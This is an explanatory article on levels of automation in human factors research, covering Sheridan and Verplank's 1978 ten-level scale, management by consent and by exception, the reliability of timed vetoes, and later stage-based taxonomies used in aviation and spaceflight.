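# Levels of automation: how they set a machine's authority, and why their number is disputed

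## Supervisory control and the origin of levels of automation

A level of automation is a named division of work and authority between a person and a machine. At one level, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves; at another, it acts unless the person objects. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, arrange these levels in scales, most with about five to ten steps. They apply the scales to autopilots, drones, cars and industrial control rooms. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people could operate underwater robots from a distance.

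### Automation, autonomy and authority

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) follows Parasuraman and Riley in defining automation as the execution by a machine, usually a computer, of a function that a person used to carry out. Sheridan's *Automation* defines it more broadly, as everything that machines do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could do it directly. Neither definition specifies how much the machine may do on its own. Describing that requires two more terms, which people tend to use interchangeably in everyday speech.

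Autonomy is what a machine can do without human input, whether or not anyone permits it. Authority is what the machine may decide or do, and whether a person can stop or override it. In *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, Olson and Wuennenberg make nearly the same distinction, but they use "authority" only when the operator cannot override the machine's control inputs.

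A machine can have autonomy without authority. Suppose a drone is on a collision course, and its computer can detect the other aircraft, work out an escape manoeuvre and fly it. Under management by consent, the drone still needs its operator's approval before it manoeuvres, so it has all the autonomy the task needs but no authority to use it. If the designers switch it to management by exception, the drone manoeuvres at once and the operator can intervene afterwards. This gives it more authority without changing its abilities. A machine can also lack the ability to use authority it is given. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, as Inagaki (2003) described it in *Adaptive Automation*, calls out "climb" and gives the pilots five seconds to begin, but it has no mechanical means of starting the climb itself, even if it were permitted to.

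*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) similarly divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot that can perform every part of a job but begins nothing until a person tells it to is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed. Calling it "semi-autonomous" hides the difference. The levels of the 1978 scale mostly concern authority. They specify who chooses, who approves and who must be told, on the assumption that the machine can do its part.

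### Supervisory control

Authority becomes a practical question whenever a person directs a machine that runs by itself for a while. Sheridan calls this supervisory control. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), he defines it as a situation in which a person interprets events with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which a computer then works towards automatically.

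Supervisory control usually involves two layers of computer. One, which Sheridan calls human-interactive, is near the operator, displays the state of the system and accepts commands in terms that people use. The other, the task-interactive computer, is near the robot arm or the aircraft and makes rapid small corrections. The link between them may be slow. Delay was an early reason for interest in supervisory control, because a person who steers a machine on the Moon by hand has to wait after each movement to see its effect. If the remote computer can finish a short task alone, the operator waits only once per task.

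*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, treats supervisory control as the third wave in the design of human-machine systems since the Second World War. In the first wave, engineers concentrated on displays and controls. In the second, they analysed person and machine together as one control loop, a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. In the third, the computer runs that loop and the person oversees it. The workshop's members thought designers understood the first two waves well but were "neophytes" at the third, which industry and government were adopting anyway.

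Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Olson and Wuennenberg apply these activities to drone operation, using the example of an operator whom air traffic control orders to change the drone's route.

- **Plan.** The operator decides whether to change the heading or insert new waypoints, works out which displays will show that the change has succeeded, and checks that the drone's navigation equipment can manage the new route.
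- **Teach.** The operator enters the new targets. An entry can do more than the operator meant: on conventional aircraft, a change to the horizontal route can alter the planned climb or descent.
- **Monitor.** The operator watches whether the drone does what the plan predicted. Pilots of automated aircraft tend to check particular displays just after an entry, and a deviation that escapes this first look may be hard to find later.
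- **Intervene.** If something goes wrong, the operator gives new instructions or takes manual control. The second option may barely exist. Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, offered only a limited form of it when Olson and Wuennenberg wrote.
- **Learn.** The operator draws lessons for the next flight, which requires some understanding of why the system behaved as it did.

Other lists divide the same work into six entries. In 1984 Sheridan separated noticing that the machine has failed or finished from the rest of monitoring, and in his essay on automation he listed diagnosing problems separately.

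### What supervision demands of the operator

Three terms describe the condition of the person who does this work, and researchers judge levels of automation largely by their effects on them.

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and mental capacity in the time available. It can be too low or too high, and a supervisor may experience both in one shift when a few busy minutes follow hours of watching.

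Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. De Winter and colleagues illustrate it with a driver who sees the turned front wheel of a parked car, understands that the car may pull out, and expects to have to brake. A driver who does not notice the wheel fails at the first step and so cannot do the other two.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in noticing a fault and taking over after a machine has been doing the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discusses the usual industrial arrangement, in which the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then has to take over when the task is hardest and their recent practice is most limited. But De Winter and colleagues point to driving experiments in which automation improved situation awareness, probably because motivated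 drivers used the freed attention to watch the road.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) observe that researchers had traditionally assigned each task either to the human or to the machine, and had only more recently discussed intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved. Sheridan and Verplank had arrived at intermediate levels two decades earlier while working on a different problem, how to get work done under water.

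### Undersea robots and the 1978 report

In the 1970s the US Navy wanted better teleoperators, which are vehicles or arms with their own sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. The Naval Ocean Systems Center was developing a manipulator for a free-swimming submersible, and the Office of Naval Research paid for Sheridan's work on supervisory control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). This work produced a 188-page technical report on undersea tasks, control hardware, programming languages for manipulators, human performance and theoretical models. Its abstract includes the phrase "degree of automation" but no reference to a scale of levels.

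Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* describes how neither automatic nor manual control was good enough for submersibles with no cable to the surface. Automatic control could manage only simple courses, either programmed in advance or aimed at a target. Manual control meant steering by slow-scan video, in which a new picture arrives only at intervals, and Verplank found this practically impossible without a display that predicted where the vehicle would be.

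Fully autonomous devices would have removed the need to steer. Sheridan and Verplank granted their appeal but wrote, in a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, that neither such devices nor "the understanding to build such devices" existed. This was a serious obstacle undersea, where many tasks vary too much for fixed automation. Failures at depth are also expensive, which favours cautious design. The MIT group therefore proposed adding modest computer aid to teleoperators and leaving at least the higher-level planning and decisions to people.

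The ten levels provided a way to describe partial automation. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* presents them as an answer to the then-popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and adds that the levels in the report were never meant to guide design. Sheridan held to his objection to this two-way choice, and in his essay on automation he calls it "silly" to treat automation and human intelligence as mutually exclusive.

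An experimental arm at MIT occupied the middle ground between manual and automatic control. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes its control system, SUPERMAN, which left the unpredictable parts of a task to the operator and gave the well-defined subtasks to the computer. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut by hand and recorded the position. On command, the computer gripped the nut, turned it by 180 degrees and pulled. If the force exceeded a set threshold, the nut was still on the thread, so the computer let go, returned and turned again until the nut came free. The operator did not have to specify the number of turns and could stop the sequence at any time by pressing a button or pulling on the control stick.

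Sheridan and Verplank predicted that as computers improved, machines would replace certain human functions and place greater demands on others, increasing the need for good interaction between operators and machines.

### Sharing control and trading it

The 1978 report also distinguished between sharing and trading control. In the passage that de Winter and colleagues quote, a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on the same task at different times. The nut-removing program is an example of trading, because the operator positions the arm, the computer runs the sequence, and the operator then takes over again. A car that applies a gentle torque to the steering wheel while the driver steers is an example of sharing.

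Trading control can follow the phases of a job. Inagaki describes how pilots handle both the horizontal and the vertical path at take-off, may pass the vertical path to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Designers have to settle when control passes between human and machine, and who decides each change.

The choice between sharing and trading control affects the out-of-the-loop problem, since a person who has traded control away is supervising and no longer acting. De Winter and colleagues disagree about how to solve this problem for drivers. One of them defends shared steering because it keeps the driver engaged and able to catch the automation's errors. Another thinks traded control is more promising for road safety. They conclude that trading is better in simple environments and sharing is better in moderately complex ones.

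The distinction between sharing and trading depends on what counts as one task. When a driver steers and a computer holds the speed, Inagaki calls this a form of sharing, which he names partitioning, because he treats driving as one function that the two divide between them. De Winter and colleagues treat steering and speed control as separate tasks, so they would describe the same arrangement as the driver trading speed control to the computer. A level of automation also depends on the size of the task, which Sheridan and Verplank addressed in the title of their table.

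### The original table

The table's title restricted the levels to decisions that a person and a computer make together, and to "a single elemental decisive step" at a time. Johnson and colleagues, who went back to the report, describe the table as three pages long, with three columns. The first column described the interaction in words, the second listed the human's functions, and the third listed the computer's. Arrows between the second and third columns showed which functions had to come before others in each row.

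Sheridan and Verplank built the rows from a short set of elements: request options, get options, select an action, approve it, start it, and tell the person about it. At level 1, the human gets the options, selects one and starts the action, and the computer's column is empty. At higher levels, the computer takes over functions from the human, and the rows add the requests, approvals and reports needed when the two divide the work.

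Johnson and colleagues redraw level 6 and add the reporting functions of level 8 to show all the elements at once. This composite is not an original row. It pairs the functions as follows.

| Human's function | Computer's function |
|---|---|
| Request options | Get options |
| Request a selection | Select an action |
| Approve the action | Start the action |
| Request a report | Tell the human what it did |

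Even this fuller form has no function for stopping in either column, although the description in the first column has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it".

Most later readers have met the levels as a single column of ten short descriptions, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. Sheridan helped shorten them. Inagaki reprints a condensed version from Sheridan's 1992 work, and the version in Johnson and colleagues comes from an article Sheridan wrote with Parasuraman and Wickens. The short list is easier to remember and print, but it leaves out the arrows and the separate column for the human. Nearly every line therefore describes what the computer does, and readers have to work out what the person must do first and what each party is waiting for.

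The loss of the title did more damage, because a level in the original table describes only one decision. A drone that reports its position without human involvement but leaves collision avoidance to manual control is at two very different levels at once and has no obvious level as a whole. Johnson and colleagues find that researchers gradually extended the scale from the single step to all the activity of complex systems and teams. They quote Sheridan as saying that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

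The condensed list also omitted a footnote in which Sheridan and Verplank indicated that other variations on the rows of their ten-level table were possible. They did not claim that there were only ten levels.

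## How each of the ten levels divides a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published their condensed version of the ten levels in 2000, and Gawron (2019) reprints it in *Automation in Aviation*. The National Research Council's report on automation, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), already contained nearly the same wording.

Suppose a drone is inspecting a pipeline and a storm lies across its route, fifteen minutes ahead. The decision is which way to go round it. The autopilot holds the drone's course and height at every level, because those are separate decisions with their own levels. The levels here differ only in how they divide the choice of a new route between the operator and the computer.

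1. The computer gives no help. The operator studies the weather display, works out a detour and enters the new waypoints.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options. It displays every detour the drone has enough fuel to fly, and the operator picks one.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few. The operator picks from three detours and does not see the rest.
4. The computer suggests one option. It recommends passing north of the storm, and the operator can follow the advice or ignore it.
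5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Until the operator presses a button, the drone stays on its old route.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts. The display announces that the drone will turn north in 30 seconds, and it turns unless the operator stops it.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the operator. The drone turns north and a message follows.
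8. The computer acts and informs the operator only if asked. An operator who wonders why the drone has turned has to request the reason.
9. The computer acts and informs the operator only if it decides to. Its program might send a message only when a detour adds more than ten minutes to the flight.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the operator. The drone turns north without a message, and nothing the operator enters affects the choice.

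The table below gives the same ten levels by role. "Permits" refers to whoever can keep the new route from starting.

| Level | Produces options | Chooses | Permits | Executes | Computer informs operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | No |
| 2 | Computer (all) | Operator | Operator | Operator, by hand or through the computer | Of the options |
| 3 | Computer (a few) | Operator | Operator | Operator, by hand or through the computer | Of the options |
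| 4 | Computer (one) | Operator, who may reject it | Operator | Operator, by hand or through the computer | Of the suggestion |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Operator, by approving | Computer | Before acting |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Operator, by staying silent | Computer | Before acting |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Always, afterwards |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | If asked |
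| 9 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | If its program so decides |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Never |

The "Executes" column shows that levels 4 and 5 can differ very little. The National Research Council explains that at levels 2 to 4 a designer can let the operator carry out the action by hand or through the machine. An air traffic controller who accepts a suggested instruction might speak it to the pilot over the radio, or send it by data link with a single keystroke. Above level 4, the operator can no longer carry out the action by hand. A drone operator who presses a key to load the suggested detour at level 4 makes the same movement, with the same result, as one who presses "approve" at level 5, but the level 4 operator could also have typed in the waypoints. The Council found this awkward, so it put execution on a separate scale with two values.

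### Three questions on one ladder

The levels differ in three ways. Levels 1 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers: none at level 1, all of them at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. Levels 5 to 7 differ in whether the computer needs the operator's permission to act. At level 5 the operator must approve the action, at level 6 the computer acts unless the operator objects within a set time, and at level 7 it needs no permission. From level 7 to level 10 the computer chooses and acts in the same way, and only its reporting to the operator changes: it reports always at level 7, on request at level 8, at its own discretion at level 9 and never at level 10.

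A designer could answer the questions about offers, permission and reports separately. Four kinds of offer, three kinds of permission and four kinds of report give 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 nominal combinations, of which the list includes ten. The figure of 48 does not come from a published source. It counts levels 1 to 4 under "approval", since nothing happens at those levels until the operator acts.

Some of the 48 combinations are senseless or redundant. A computer that shows the operator nothing cannot sensibly invite a veto, which rules out four. If the computer offers nothing and waits for the operator to do everything, control is manual, and the four kinds of report are equivalent because there is no computer action to report. Counting those four as one removes three more combinations and leaves 41.

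Several of the remaining combinations would work in the storm example. The computer could show three detours with the recommended one at the top, fly that one after 30 seconds unless the operator picks another, and always confirm what it did. This arrangement offers a few options as in level 3, gives the operator limited time to intervene as in level 6, and reports afterwards as in level 7, so it matches none of the ten levels.

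The list also leaves gaps within the levels it names. At levels 5 and 6 it specifies what the computer must tell the operator before acting, but not what it must tell them afterwards. A drone that announces its detour, waits 30 seconds and turns is at level 6 whether or not it later confirms the turn. The list also doesn't specify whether the operator can cancel an action that has already begun. This may matter little for a detour, because the operator can usually turn the drone back, but it matters a great deal if the computer is deciding whether to drop a package. Adding a fourth question, whether the operator can stop an action once it has begun, with a yes or no answer, would double the number of combinations to 96.

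Level 10 is especially hard to interpret. "Ignoring the human" could mean that the computer sends the operator no reports, which continues the series from level 7. It could also mean that the computer obeys no commands, which is a much larger change because the operator loses authority. The drone in the example above neither sends reports nor obeys commands.

One argument for keeping the single ladder is that the three answers tend to change together in practice, since a menu is of little use when the computer needs no permission. Ten short lines are also easier to discuss than a grid of 48. In addition, the National Research Council ordered the levels on the principle that higher ones leave the human fewer degrees of freedom in selecting an action. This holds fairly well up to level 7, because each step either removes options from the display or makes it harder for the operator to keep the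 computer from acting. It fails between levels 7 and 9, where the operator has no part in selecting the action and only the reports change.

A higher level can leave the operator with more practical control. For example, a level 6 drone might give 30 seconds' warning before it turns and never confirm what it did, while a level 7 drone turns at once and leaves a message on the screen. An operator who looks up every two minutes will usually miss the warning, but will find the message and can reverse the turn. The Council itself cautions that its scales are qualitative and relative, and denies that they are "dimensional, ordinal representations". The steps are therefore not necessarily equal in size, and a system at level 8 does not necessarily have twice as much automation as one at level 4.

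### Management by consent and management by exception

Two terms describe the permission part of the list without numbers: management by consent, in which the machine waits for approval, and management by exception, in which it acts unless someone objects. Billings, a NASA researcher, set them out in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a report on airliner cockpit design.

Billings describes consent as an arrangement in which the automation runs by itself once given its goals, but needs its manager's agreement before starting a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The first example he knew of in an aircraft was the Airbus A320. Its computers could store a complete programmed descent, but the aircraft stayed at cruising altitude until a pilot enabled the descent. This arrangement is level 5 on the ten-level list.

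Billings's example of management by exception is the flight management system, the computer that stores an airliner's route and flies it. It conducts the whole flight as programmed unless the pilots enter a change, as they often must when air traffic control alters their path during the descent. Level 6 is the clearest case of management by exception on the list because it gives the operator time to object. Level 7 also qualifies if the operator can still reverse the action after reading the message. At levels 8 and 9, the term fits only loosely because operators can object only to actions they happen to notice or ask about, and at level 10 it no longer applies. Neither term applies to levels 1 to 4, because the machine starts nothing on its own at those levels.

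The boundary between consent and exception is debatable. Billings remarks that, taken to its logical conclusion, the consent principle covers even the yaw damper of an older airliner, because the pilots can switch it off. (A yaw damper makes constant small rudder movements to stop the nose from swinging from side to side.) On this reading, almost any machine with an off switch would work by consent. The ten-level list suggests a narrower reading, in which the damper works by exception because the pilots do not approve its individual movements, which continue until someone objects.

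Billings adds a third category, autonomous operation, in which the machine follows its designers' instructions and requires no attention from the pilots. The A320's flight computers will not let a pilot bank or pitch the aircraft beyond set limits, unless the pilot switches off parts of the system or flies below the values at which the protection cuts out. For this one decision, the A320 comes close to level 10. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 had similar protection, but pilots could override it by pushing harder on the controls. Billings observes that hard limits put designers, rather than pilots, "in the position of ultimate command". This corrects the wording of level 10, because a computer that ignores its operator is still carrying out a decision its designers made months or years earlier, without knowing the conditions of the flight.

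Consent and exception differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator doesn't respond, the drone stays on its route towards the storm at level 5 but turns north at level 6. The better default depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose that one proposed detour in ten is bad, that the operator always judges correctly after looking, and that a request lapses if nobody answers it in time. For every ten unanswered requests, the drone then misses nine good detours under consent and takes one bad detour under exception. Exception is the better choice as long as a bad detour does less than nine times as much harm as missing a good one. That is probably true if the alternative is flying into a thunderstorm, but it may not be if the detour might take the drone into the approach path of an airport.

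The National Research Council made a compatible recommendation for air traffic control, that decisions with more uncertainty and risk should have lower levels of automation. Handing an aircraft over from one controller to the next has predictable consequences and little risk, so a computer can reasonably do it alone. An instruction sent to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. Airline pilots seem to think similarly. The 206 who answered the survey in *Automation Management Strategies* strongly preferred consent, but leaned towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical.

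Neither arrangement guarantees that the operator actually decides. Billings favoured consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the system is about to do, but he insisted that the consent be informed, and he thought researchers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. An operator who approves every detour without reading it is nominally working at level 5, but in practice at something like level 7. This worry is realistic, since *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) found that pilots often missed conflicts in the actions awaiting their approval.

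Under management by exception, the operator instead has to notice that something needs an objection and then judge whether it is serious enough to interrupt a machine that is usually right. Dekker and Woods call this a dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They studied plans to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths, which would turn the air traffic controller into a manager of exceptions.

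### The timed veto at level 6

Level 6 gives the operator a fixed period to object. To use it, they must first look at the screen in time, and a short calculation shows how uncertain this can be.

Let T be the length of the veto window in seconds, and let m be the average time before a busy operator next looks at the drone's display. Assume that the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, which means that the operator is equally likely to look in any given second, however long they have already been away. The chance that the window closes before the operator looks is then

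P(unseen) = exp(−T/m).

If the window is 30 seconds and the operator takes 20 seconds on average to look, this probability is exp(−1.5), or about 22%. If the operator becomes busier and the average rises to 60 seconds, it is exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

The table extends the calculation to bad detours, using the illustrative assumption that an operator who sees one recognises that it is bad seven times out of ten and stops it before the window closes.

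| Average time until the operator looks | Proposals that pass unseen | Bad detours that the drone begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | 33% |
| 20 seconds | 22% | 46% |
| 60 seconds | 61% | 72% |
| 120 seconds | 78% | 85% |

With the same operator, a level 5 drone would begin 30% of the bad detours, since it waits for an answer and the operator wrongly approves three in ten. A level 7 drone would begin all of them, although the operator might reverse some later. The level 6 drone's share can be almost anywhere between these two figures. Whether it behaves more like a system that asks for approval or one that acts without asking depends only on the operator's workload, because its software, 30-second window and official level are the same in every row of the table.

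This is why the authority a person exercises can differ from the nominal level. The nominal level defines what the operator may do, and at level 6 the operator may always refuse. The authority they exercise also depends on whether they see the proposal, have time to understand it and can recognise a bad one. An accident investigator who read only the specification would conclude that the operator had accepted the northern route. But in 61% of cases at the busier setting, the operator would not have known about the route until the drone was already turning.

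The figures are somewhat optimistic, because a glance in the last second counts as enough. If the operator needs ten seconds to read the proposal and respond, the glance must come in the first 20 seconds of the window. The chance of missing the proposal then rises from 22% to 37% for the less busy operator, and from 61% to 72% for the busier one.

The exponential assumption also affects the result. An operator who checks the drone every 40 seconds exactly has the same average wait of 20 seconds, but misses 25% of the windows. One who checks every 30 seconds misses none, although the exponential formula gives about 14% for an average wait of 15 seconds. Regular checks therefore protect the operator's chance to veto better than irregular ones, provided that the interval is no longer than the window.

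Operators of several drones can rarely keep up a regular scan. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones) describes people as serial processors of complex problems, who can switch quickly between tasks but solve only one at a time, so the other tasks form a queue. Suppose the storm crosses the routes of four drones, and all four open a 30-second window at once. If each proposal takes 15 seconds to judge, the operator can deal with only two before the other two drones turn by themselves. The formula would not help here because it treats each wait as a matter of chance, and these two misses are certain.

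*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* describes an experiment with 74 participants in which vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busy for a larger share of the time. It follows that m tends to rise with workload and is not a fixed property of a person or a control room. A storm that affects several drones at once increases both the number of proposals and the wait for each, so the veto is least reliable when operators have the most to check.

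Designers can strengthen it in a few ways, each with a drawback. A longer window gives the operator more chance to look, but to keep the share of proposals that expire unseen below 5%, the window must be about three times the average wait, m. If the average wait is 60 seconds, the window must be three minutes, in which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour gets five kilometres closer to the storm. An alarm can shorten the wait for one drone but helps less when four alarms sound together. Designers could also start the countdown only when the operator opens the message. No proposal would then expire unseen, but a drone whose message stays closed would fly on towards the storm, just as it would at level 5. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) warn in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that such delays can make a mission miss its scheduled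 times on target.

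## Assigning separate levels to separate functions

The storm example concerned one decision, which way to fly round the weather. The same inspection drone also searches its thermal images for leaks, works out which warm spots matter, and flies a second pass over any that its operator wants to see again. Its computer might do nearly all of the searching but leave the operator to choose which spots to revisit, so no single level fits the whole drone.

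The ten-level list also has no proper place for machines that take no part in choosing an action. An alarm that monitors an engine's temperature and suggests no action would count as level 1, where the computer offers no help. Wiener's 1987 scheme, as Gawron describes it, avoids this problem by using two scales, one for how much the computer monitors and one for how much it controls. The engine alarm is high on monitoring and low on control, while an autopilot that holds a heading and checks nothing else is nearly the opposite.

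### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, which it takes from a simple model of how people handle information.

In information acquisition, the computer gathers data and brings it to the operator's attention. Low automation might be a camera that turns where the operator directs it, and high automation might be a filter that shows only unusual images. Information analysis covers calculation and prediction, from projecting an aircraft's track as a line on a display to combining a dozen readings into a single danger score. Decision selection is the choice between possible actions, which is the stage the ten-level list describes. Action implementation is carrying out that choice, by hand, by machine or partly by each.

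The designer gives each stage its own level, and the result is a profile instead of a number. The leak-finding drone might have this one:

| Stage | Level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High | Aims the camera, discards ordinary images and lists the warm spots, hottest first | Reads the list |
| Information analysis | Medium | Compares each spot with earlier flights and estimates the chance of a leak | Interprets the estimate |
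| Decision selection | Low | Lists the possible responses: a second pass, a repair crew or neither | Chooses one |
| Action implementation | Medium | Flies the second pass | Gives the order |

On the ten-level list this drone is at level 2, because the computer displays all the options and the operator picks. That level describes the choice accurately, but it leaves out the earlier filtering, in which the computer discarded most of the images. If the filter drops five of every hundred leaks, even a perfect operator can respond to only 95. High automation at an early stage can therefore restrict what a person decides later, even when the person keeps full authority over the decision.

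### How to choose the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing a profile. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and checks four effects on the person: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right) and loss of skill. The designer adjusts the levels, then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do. These checks may change the levels again, so the designer repeats the process.

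Suppose each flight of the leak drone produces six hours of thermal video. Almost nobody can watch that attentively, so workload is a reason to automate acquisition at a high level. The right level for analysis is less clear. If the computer also judged whether each spot was a leak, the operator would have less to do, but would stop practising the judgement needed to catch the computer's mistakes. A medium level is a compromise between reducing workload and preserving that skill.

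Suppose the computer marks 20 spots as probable leaks and 15 of them are real. If an operator looks at every mark, the five false ones waste a few minutes. If the computer could shut the pipeline by itself, the same five errors would cause five needless shutdowns. The software is equally reliable in both cases, but the difference in consequences justifies a high level of automation for finding possible leaks and a low one for responding to them.

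The order of the checks matters because a reliable machine can still fail the first one. An operator has very little reason to keep checking a filter that is right 999 times in 1,000, and so may become more complacent with it than with a filter that fails every day. A designer who started with reliability could approve the more reliable filter without asking who would notice its rare errors.

The paper offers the model as an "objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. This is partly right, since a designer can measure workload or count errors. But the procedure does not specify how to weigh the effects against each other, such as how much situation awareness is worth losing for a given fall in workload, so two careful teams could follow every step and choose different profiles.

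### Endsley and Kaber's allocation table

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber also divide a task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Monitoring covers most of what Parasuraman and colleagues call acquisition and analysis. Endsley and Kaber separate generating options from selecting one, which Parasuraman and colleagues combine in a single decision stage. Implementing is much the same in both models.

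Endsley and Kaber assign each of four functions to the human, the computer or both. This allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 allocations, and they name ten of them.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
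| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

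The name of level 9 is unfortunate, because Sheridan's "supervisory control" covers most of the table.

The table shows the human's part much more clearly than the short ten-level list does. In batch processing, for example, a person decides everything and a computer carries out the orders. The short list has no separate line for this familiar arrangement, because the computer's help on that list starts with offering options.

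Nobody would build some of the 71 unnamed allocations, but others are plausible. A security system might watch a building alone and leave everything after the alarm to a guard. In the table, the computer monitors alone only at level 10, where it also does everything else. Levels 2 to 9 all have "both" under monitoring, so they barely distinguish one way of sensing from another. For example, the leak drone is a rigid system if its operator must choose from the computer's list. A drone that shows its operator all six hours of video is also a rigid system, provided the other three functions stay the same.

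The computer's role also shrinks in some functions as the levels rise. The human regains a share of implementing between levels 3 and 4, the computer loses its share of selecting between levels 6 and 7, and the human regains a share of generating options between levels 7 and 8. Endsley and Kaber tested the ten levels with thirty people in a simulated control task, for which a range of distinct allocations may have been more useful than a steady increase in automation.

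### The European air traffic taxonomy

Save and Feuerberg kept the four stages proposed in 2000 and wrote new levels for each. They were working for SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, and needed to classify real tools. Save (2014), in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, explains that the ten-level scale was essentially about decisions and had to be adapted considerably for the other stages, including by giving each a different number of levels.

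A 2012 taxonomy has five levels of automation for acquisition, five for analysis, six for decisions and eight for action. Each function also has a level 0 for purely manual work. Level 1 covers a person working with simple aids such as paper, which is not automation in the usual sense. For action, the levels above that start with step-by-step support, continue with supporting and automatically executing whole sequences, and end with full automation.

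One of Save's examples is the airliner collision-avoidance system, which could call out "climb" but could not start the climb. Pilots had to disconnect the autopilot and follow the command by hand. Airbus later connected the system to the autopilot, which, if already engaged, now flies the manoeuvre while the pilots watch. They can still disconnect it. Save puts the decision at level 4 of 6 in both versions, because the system picks the manoeuvre in each. Only the action level changes, from 2 to 6 of 8. He uses the comparison to answer people who thought the pilot was now "no longer in the loop". The crew still has to monitor the climb, talk to air traffic control and take over when the conflict is past.

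Two further examples concern tools for controllers, and in both a lower level sometimes worked better. Conflict-detection software can check for a future conflict when the controller asks, or sound an alert automatically. Both are analysis, but the automatic alert is at a higher level. According to the trial reports that Save's project reviewed, the higher level helped more in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the software predicted their paths less accurately, and nuisance alerts made the automatic version less useful. The on-request version was still useful there.

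The other tool helps controllers space out arriving aircraft. In one configuration it displayed "G" for an aircraft that should gain two minutes or more, and "LL" for one that should lose six or more. In another it gave an exact ground speed and a time to begin the descent. The exact version could have produced a more orderly queue, but the terrain and the layout of the airspace often kept controllers from following it. Controllers preferred the vaguer advice. They could follow "LL" by slowing the aircraft down or bringing it down early in steps, but they had to ignore the exact version altogether when they could not assign the speed it gave.

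Separate columns also helped Save question the common belief that aircraft are more automated than air traffic control. In his sample, ground tools were mostly for acquisition and analysis, while aircraft functions were mostly for action. A pilot's job involves more physical control than a controller's, so automating it looks more like "real" automation.

The taxonomy is based on a limited sample of 26 automated functions. Save, Tomasello and colleagues (2013) describe these functions, and the rules for including them, in *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* ("HP" stands for human performance). They wanted innovations that changed how people and machines work together, so they left out purely technical upgrades and anything already standard. Some of the functions had been tested only in research trials. Save and Feuerberg then used the same functions in developing their levels, so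 the good fit between functions and levels is not an independent test of the levels.

In Europe, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's later *Automation roadmap* also uses shorter descriptions, defining levels by the human's role. At its level 1, the "enhanced decision-maker" makes all the decisions, with an overview of all the feasible options. This description covers two stages, because the system prepares the overview and the person chooses.

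### NASA's scale for spacecraft

In 2003, NASA engineers were building a prototype flight manager for the Orbital Space Plane, a planned successor to the Space Shuttle for carrying crews. The question people asked them most often was how autonomous it should be. They found plenty of tests for finished machines, but no standard method for choosing a level of autonomy during design. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle*, by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, describes the method they developed.

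They named their four columns observe, orient, decide and act, after John Boyd's military model of decision-making, and wrote eight levels for each. At levels 1 and 2, the human does the work, with the computer as a backup or tool at most. From 3 to 5, the computer works with the human. From 6 to 8, it works independently, while the human gradually loses information and the ability to override the computer. Because every cell has its own description, we can put numbers on the leak drone's profile.

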